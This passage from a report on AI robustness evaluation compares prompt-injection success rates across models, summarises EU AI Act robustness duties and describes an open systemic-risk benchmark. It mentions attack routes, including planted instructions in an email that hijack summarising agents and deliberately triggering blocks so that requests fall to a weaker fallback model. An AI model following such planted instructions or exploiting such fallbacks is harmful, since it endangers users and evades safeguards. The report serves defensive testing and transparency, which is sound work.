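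Even on the benchmark that both companies used, the results aren't exactly comparable. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 8.5% against Astra. Anthropic's figure comes from 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's from 1,810. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection and tested Astra with safeguards that OpenAI doesn't list. These settings gave Fable 5.1 no obvious advantage, so it was probably harder to hijack in this test, though the ratio between the two rates is less certain.

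Some of the available figures for Google's models come from a competitor. Anthropic's card gives 9.2% within 15 attempts for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best result among the other companies' models it compared. As far as Anthropic knows, Gray Swan tested those models through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards. Such figures don't show which entry points Google itself tests or how much protection its products add. Meta's models appear in an outside test of harmful requests, described below, which doesn't measure prompt injection.

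### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

The European Union's AI Act contains two separate duties on robustness, and neither sets a maximum attack success rate.

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, those whose effects could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety or fundamental rights. According to *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. Emmerson and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify which technical tests count as good evidence. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

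The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the requirements of Article 55.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to change their behavior by exploiting weaknesses. The threats it names include altered inputs and poisoned training data. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system. The original Act applied most high-risk duties from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so providers should check whether Article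 15 applies yet.

The insurer probably has neither duty. It uses models that other companies provide, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not settling repair claims. Other laws may still apply, such as data protection law.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organizations evaluate and document how secure and resilient their systems are, but following it is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. Most of the sample report is therefore good practice for the insurer rather than a legal requirement.

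### An open test based on the Code of Practice

Emmerson and colleagues built a public test around the four systemic risks in the Code of Practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. They took 1,188 items from 19 existing benchmarks and ran them on 18 models under three conditions:

- *Baseline.* The model receives the original item.
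- *Altered.* The model receives the item in different words, in a more formal or casual style, or in a different form such as a request for steps. In a fourth variation, a follow-up message asks the model to reconsider its answer.
- *Agentic.* Another model embeds the request in a simulated workplace, with a job description for the AI, invented documents and earlier conversation.

The final score leaves out the baseline because models may have seen the published items in training. The *average* score combines the altered and agentic results. The *worst-case* score averages each item's lowest score across all altered and agentic versions. Higher scores indicate safer behavior.

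| Model | Baseline | Altered | Agentic | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 87 | 93 | 90 | 73 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 79 | 79 | 66 | 72 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 74 | 73 | 72 | 72 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72 | 69 | 52 | 60 | 31 |

Gemma and Llama have almost the same average, but Llama's worst-case score is 14 points lower, apparently because its failures are spread over more items. Across all 18 models, the worst-case score is about 15 to 37 points below the average. Rewording had little effect on most models' overall scores. The agentic condition lowered the scores of 11 models and raised those of seven, so a baseline score would have been a poor guide to how a model behaves in a longer task.

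Part of the drop from average to worst case comes from the extra chances to fail. If a model handles each of five versions of a question safely 90% of the time, and failures are independent, it handles all five safely only 59% of the time, even if the wording makes no difference. Asking the original question five times would show how much of the drop is due to repetition.

The alterations also changed the meaning of some requests. A person who compared 96 altered or agentic versions with the originals judged that 83% tested the same harm. For manipulation, only four of the eight paraphrases did, which is too small a sample to be reliable. Two language models graded the answers that had no fixed scoring rule. Their agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.78 and 0.79, compared with 0.82 between two people. The graders came from Anthropic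 and OpenAI, whose models had the highest scores. A grader from a third company would be a useful check for bias, though this overlap doesn't prove there was any.

Users of the public dashboard can also include a model's general ability in its rating. If *s* is the safety score, *c* the capability score and *w* the weight given to capability, the rating is:

rating = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

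With a safety score of *s* = 80 and a weight of *w* = 0.5, a model with a capability score of 20 gets a rating of 80, and one with a capability score of 60 gets 57. Both models did equally well on the safety tests, but the second is rated lower because a failure by a more capable model could do more harm. Anyone who quotes a rating therefore has to state the weight.

The "worst case" is only the worst of a few prepared versions, because nobody searched for versions that would defeat a particular model. An adaptive attacker would probably find worse ones. Emmerson and colleagues don't present the dashboard as proof of safety or legal compliance, but its users may not realize how limited the scores are. Of 21 surveyed people who had explored it, 20 said they understood what a score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it doesn't represent. An evaluation report should therefore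 state, next to the score, what the testers left out.

### What a report can withhold

A detailed report can help attackers. Anthropic points out that one email with planted instructions, sent to a thousand inboxes, could compromise every agent that summarizes it. Anyone could reuse a working attack text, so testers have good reason to keep it private, especially before the vulnerability is fixed. Keeping test items private also keeps them out of training data, where they could raise a model's score without making it safer against new attacks. Hiding how a defense works is less effective, as the attacks on MELON showed.

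The insurer can keep the attack texts, the test documents and the guard model's exact settings private and still publish meaningful results, as long as it states, for each type of attack, the entry point, the number of distinct techniques, how the testers chose them, and the numbers of attempts and successes. An independent auditor could check the private material against that description. The insurer could also publish a *cryptographic hash* of the test files, a short code that changes if any file changes, so readers can tell whether two scores came from the same test.

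Untested entry points are harder to report. Managers need to know that nobody tested photographs, but dishonest claimants could exploit this if a public report mentioned it. The public version could state that the results cover only two of six known entry points, and the managers and the auditor could receive the full list. This is reasonable for a few weeks while the testers cover the rest. If it lasted for years, customers would be relying on a system whose gaps they couldn't assess.

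A report should also make clear when it omits information. Anthropic released its *Risk Report* (2026) with redactions and included a section on their scope. Readers who know that some of the evidence is private can give less weight to conclusions that depend on it.

Restrictions on outside testers can also make results harder to interpret. For security reasons, Anthropic now requires testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, so Gray Swan's results include answers from the older models that respond when a request is blocked. Readers can use Anthropic's fallback figures to separate the models, but those figures also show that every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in the coding tests went through the older model. An attacker could use that information by trying to trigger a block on purpose. But customers need it more, because it shows them which part of the system to fix or avoid, and a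 determined attacker could probably find the same weakness by experiment.
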